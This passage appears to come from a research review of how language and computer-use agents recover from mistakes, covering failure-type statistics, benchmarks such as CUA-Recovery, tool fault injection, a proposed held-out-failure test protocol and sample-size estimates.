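| Syntax error | 18 | 17 | 14 |
| Stuck in a loop | 40 | 28 | 29 |
| Tool-use error | 17 | 19 | 15 |
| Long-context failure | 12 | 9 | 10 |
| Other or unclassified | 32 | 17 | 20 |

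Loops fell from 40 to 28 with demonstrations alone and to 29 with takeovers, so takeovers did not reduce them further. This is surprising because takeovers such as the yamllint repair show an expert breaking out of a long stall, and should therefore help most with loops. The filter against repetitive trajectories may have removed many of the rescues that would have taught the student to escape. The 20 extra solved tasks came mainly from fewer wrong solutions and wrong files, though chance could account for differences of 6 or 11 tasks.

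In both studies, a language model assigned one failure type to each failed run. Li and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.7. Lauffer and colleagues used GPT-5 and showed it only the last 20 turns, which clearly show a loop but usually not a bad decision made at turn 10. Their procedure follows an earlier study in which such labels matched human labels 87% of the time. Neither team recorded which types the experts had corrected, so readers can't tell from the tables which failures the corrections covered.

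### Starting agents inside a failure

CUA-Recovery puts the agent into a failure state and has it continue. In one case, a user asks for his usual order from a restaurant. The model Kimi-K3 fails to open the order history at step 3, builds on that mistake, and reports at step 43 that the task is complete.

Hu and colleagues chained tasks from MyPCBench, which simulates a personal computer with up to 17 applications, into 477 longer workflows. A program executed each workflow and recorded the correct value at every step. Six agents attempted the workflows, and the researchers traced each failure to its root cause, the earliest uncorrected mistake after which the agent's values differed from the correct ones. They repaired any unrelated earlier mistakes, replayed the attempt to a point 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 steps after the root cause, and had the agent under test continue from there. That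 agent saw the task and the history but got no warning.

The test set has 2,250 such states from 619 failures in 100 workflows. The median delay before an error showed was 17 steps. In 60% of the failures where the error showed at all, the first evidence came at the last step.

No agent did well. The best result in any condition was 25.5%, by GPT-5.5, counting a state as solved if any of three runs completed the task. Differences between the strongest agents mean little because these agents fail less often and so supplied few states. GPT-5.5 had 69 across all six depths, or about a dozen per depth, which gives a score near 25% a standard error of about 13 points.

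Runs in which the agent remarked that something was wrong with the earlier work succeeded only slightly more often than the rest (15.6% versus 12.2%). Agents often identified a problem but then left the damaged file or record unchanged, or only partly repaired it.

To create training data, the researchers had the student model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, continue from failure states in 377 other workflows with a hint about the mistake. The first hint named the faulty step, the second added the evidence against it, and the third listed the affected data. The student had eight tries with each hint, and if all of them failed, a stronger model had one try. The researchers used an automatic check to keep only continuations that completed the task, and removed the hints before training. This produced 8,577 recoveries.

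They also trained a control student on the same number of tokens from successful runs of the same workflows. No other language-agent study discussed here compares recovery data with error-free data this directly.

| Training | Notices the inherited error | Partial credit | Completes the task from a failure state | MyPCBench, clean start | Odysseys, clean start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.9% | 5.0% | 0.2% | 9.2% | 24.1% |
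| Successful runs | 23.6% | 10.7% | 0.3% | 13.8% | 28.4% |
| Recoveries | 35.2% | 16.1% | 1.9% | 24.5% | 34.9% |

The first three columns average over the student's own failures at all six depths. Training on recoveries taught the student to notice its failures far better than training on successful runs did. Both kinds of data raised partial credit, and successful runs accounted for about half of the increase. Complete recoveries stayed very rare, at perhaps a dozen of 571 states.

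The clean-start results are more striking, but the researchers built the training workflows from MyPCBench's tasks, so it is not a fresh test. The test workflows can share parts with the training workflows for the same reason. Odysseys, a set of tasks on live websites, has new tasks and new applications. On Odysseys, the recovery-trained student scores 6.5 points higher than the control, a difference of about 1.4 standard errors. This is encouraging but far from conclusive evidence of carry-over to new environments.

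After training, the student noticed more of its own mistakes, however many steps had passed since the mistake. At 25 steps, the share it noticed rose from 15.6% to 29.0%. But from 20 steps onwards it completed none of the tasks, before or after training. The student also took over from other agents that had made mistakes. When it continued right after a mistake by Kimi-K3, it completed 16.6% of the tasks, compared with 11.6% for Kimi-K3 itself. At 20 steps after the mistake, the student completed 15.2% and Kimi-K3 completed 23.1%. Agents in this test kept only their last 20 screenshots, so by then the one that showed the mistake was about to leave the context.

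The labels for success are reliable. Ten graduate students judged the runs, and second annotators judged a 30% sample from three agents. The two sets of judgments agreed on whether the task was complete in 89% to 99% of cases (kappa 0.77 to 0.88). The automatic judge was a little stricter than people, passing 18.8% of 80 tasks when people passed 25.0%. These figures don't measure agreement on the type of error or the step that caused it.

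The measure of noticing also has a gap, because every test state and every training history contains an error. A student that had learned to suspect earlier work would score well without being any better at telling sound work from faulty work. Adding some half-finished runs with no mistakes to the test would show whether this had happened.

### Tools that fail on purpose

Injecting faults into tools avoids the labelling problem, since the experimenter knows what went wrong and when. *PALADIN* trains agents on more than 50,000 trajectories in which a tool fails and the agent recovers, with recoveries drawn from a dictionary of fault types. The recovery rate rose by between 57% and 66% in relative terms across model sizes. During use, the system also looks up recoveries from similar faults, and it kept 95.2% of its performance with tools absent from training. Although those tools were new,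 the method still depends on having seen a similar fault, because it matches each fault to a known one.

*Bench2Robust* goes further by injecting two kinds of fault: errors that the tool announces and wrong data that looks normal. Its agents train on 1,339 retail customer-service tasks and are tested on 402 held-out ones, then on airline and telecoms tasks. This again varies tasks and environments. *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* (2026), which turns an agent's failed tool calls into practice at recovering, also reports a test on unfamiliar tools, but that test evaluated the model that writes the error messages.

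No published study appears to have trained a language agent on corrections for some kinds of failure and tested it on kinds deliberately left out of training. *AgentRobustBench* (2026), which may come closest, compares an agent trained by reinforcement learning in an undisturbed environment with one trained on randomised disturbances, and describes the second agent's better handling of temporary tool errors as transfer. Those errors would count as a new kind of failure only if the training disturbances included nothing like them.

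The first agent failed 808 times when a tool broke temporarily, and the second failed 702 times. The second agent had learned to keep trying, but it often tried the wrong thing. Failures in which the agent gave up and just wrote a message fell from 380 to about 240, while failures in which it made a wrong call, typically to the same tool again with a slight change, rose from 428 to about 462.

In *Beyond Function Calling* (2026), agents responded to their first failed call by calling the same tool again in 44% to 76% of runs, depending on the model. Telling the model what was wrong with its tools helped a great deal, which suggests that these agents find diagnosis harder than repair. The agents in CUA-Recovery gained little from noticing that something was wrong, but they didn't know what the problem was and nobody told them.

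Whether a fault produces an error message matters more than most other differences between faults. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) ran 1,920 trials with six models. The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials where the tool reported an error and in 58.8% of trials where it returned a plausible but wrong value. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials where nothing was wrong, so 58.8% overstates their ability to detect wrong values. Prompting the agents to check after every call did not close the gap between the two kinds of fault.

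### A test protocol

A developer could run the missing experiment with existing tools:

1. **Sort failures by the first mistake.** *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) analysed 1,122 runs with a mistake. Reasoning and planning accounted for 46% of first mistakes but 35% of all mistakes, while faulty actions went from 24% to 45%. If the developer sorted by symptom, many planning failures would end up in the training data under another name.
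2. **Hold out whole types.** Keep every correction for those types out of training, and split the tasks as well. Search the demonstrations and the later turns of takeovers too, since experts also make mistakes and recover from them.
3. **Save failure states.** Store the environment and the full history at several distances after the mistake, and discard any state that a replay doesn't reproduce.
4. **Train two students from the same starting point.** Give one the corrections for the remaining types and the other demonstrations of equal expert cost. A third student, trained on corrections for all types, would show how much there was to gain.
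5. **Start all of them from the same saved states, without a warning.** Record whether each one notices the problem, whether it restores a workable state and whether it finishes the task. Mix in half-finished runs without mistakes to count false alarms.
6. **Run all of them on ordinary tasks from the beginning.** Look for lower success, longer runs and needless undoing of sound work.
7. **Repeat with other types held out.** One type may happen to resemble the training data.

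Broad failure categories are safer to hold out than narrow ones because people agree on them more often. In the CUADebug data, two annotators chose the same category out of five in 94.6% of cases and the same subtype out of 30 in 85.8%. Zhang and colleagues had both annotators start from labels proposed by a program, which may have raised these agreement rates.

Failure types also differ in how easily an agent recovers from them, so the students have to face the same mix of types. In *Agent-Diff* (2026), where agents use business software through its programming interface, agents with the documentation recovered from up to 54.8% of execution errors. No run that chose the wrong endpoint (the wrong function of the service) passed.

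FSR-Bench, a robotics benchmark introduced in *CARE* (2026), offers a model for step 5. Each trial starts in a failure state and succeeds if the robot restores a state from which the task can continue, so the benchmark measures recovery separately from skill at the rest of the task. The robots train on failures sampled evenly from a set range and are tested on failures sampled in proportion to how often they occur in real failed attempts.

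Step 5 also needs fixed starting states because training can make an agent fail less without making it recover better. In *ReflectPO* (2026), a standard reinforcement-learning method reduced the errors of an 8-billion-parameter agent but left its recovery rates largely unchanged. Complete recovery was 2.7 points higher with the paper's own method than with the standard one. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) found a similar pattern in models that learn to zoom in on images, where training mostly stopped the tool from spoiling answers the model already got right.

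### How many failure states the test needs

Suppose the student trained on demonstrations recovers from 50% of failure states of the held-out type, and the developer wants to detect a rise to 60%. With the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of that size, each group needs

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4] / 0.10² ≈ 384.

A slightly more exact formula gives 388 failure states per group, or roughly 390. Both students can start from the same states, so 390 are enough in total. If the two students get different results on only 30% of the states, a test that compares them state by state needs about 230.

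The required sample size rises further when failure states from the same task have correlated results. With four states per task and a correlation of 0.3, it grows by a factor of 1 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.9, to about 740.

CUA-Recovery is too small for this test. Its 2,250 states come from only 619 failures, of which about 130 began with a planning mistake. With 130 independent failures per group, the test could reliably detect only a rise of about 17 points or more. The largest single type, running out of steps, has about 80 failures. Injecting faults is the practical way to reach 390 failures, since a developer can produce as many as needed. Ideally, a smaller set of natural failures would serve as a check.

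Two further comparisons need larger samples. Showing that corrections help trained failure types 10 points more than held-out ones takes about 780 states in each of four groups. Ruling out a loss of 5 points on ordinary tasks takes over 1,200 tasks per group if the students succeed about half the time. A developer who can't run that many should at least report the interval and not treat "no significant difference" as proof that nothing got worse.

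### A general habit or particular repairs

A student that improves after corrections may have learned a general habit of checking its work and backing up when something looks wrong, which would carry over to failures nobody corrected. Or it may have learned particular repairs, such as writing a test script after a long stretch of reading, and these mostly wouldn't carry over.

Some results suggest that agents can learn a general habit of recovery. The recovery-trained student in CUA-Recovery noticed more errors at every depth of its own failures, did better than two other agents right after their mistakes, and improved on websites it had never trained on. *Lost in Recovery* (2026) suggests why a modest amount of training could have a wide effect. Computer-use agents rarely tried to return to an earlier state during ordinary work but managed it more often when prompted, so they seem to have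 an ability they don't normally use. Prompting helped much less with open models trained extensively on trajectories that only move forward, so training on many flawless demonstrations may itself weaken recovery.

Other results suggest that agents learn repairs for particular kinds of error. *When to Intervene?* (2026) found that agents that had recovered from one error were better at recovering from a later error of the same type in the same task, but found limited evidence that this helped with a different type. Those agents were learning from context within a single run, and training might generalise more widely, but this is the closest available result to a direct comparison of same and different types. The smaller ALFWorld gain in unfamiliar layouts is also consistent with agents learning particular repairs, as is the lookup of similar faults in *PALADIN*.

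The two readings probably apply to different parts of recovery. Suspecting earlier work, undoing a step and trying again are much the same in any task, and the evidence for carry-over is strongest for these skills. Diagnosis and repair depend on knowing how a particular tool or application works. Two results fit this division. The agent in *AgentRobustBench* stopped giving up but then made more wrong calls, and the student in CUA-Recovery noticed more late errors but completed none of those tasks. Recovering from only some errors may help very little. In *When to Intervene?*, agents completed 60.0% of tasks when they had recovered from every error, 18.0% when they had recovered from some, and 20.6% when they had recovered from none.

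If that division is right, corrections for a few kinds of failure could be enough to teach an agent to stop and check, but to learn repairs it would need examples or documentation for each kind of tool. In the protocol above, the student would then notice held-out failures almost as often as trained ones but finish the task less often. A student that had learned a fully general habit would improve about equally at noticing held-out failures and at finishing the task after them, while one that had learned only particular repairs would improve at neither.
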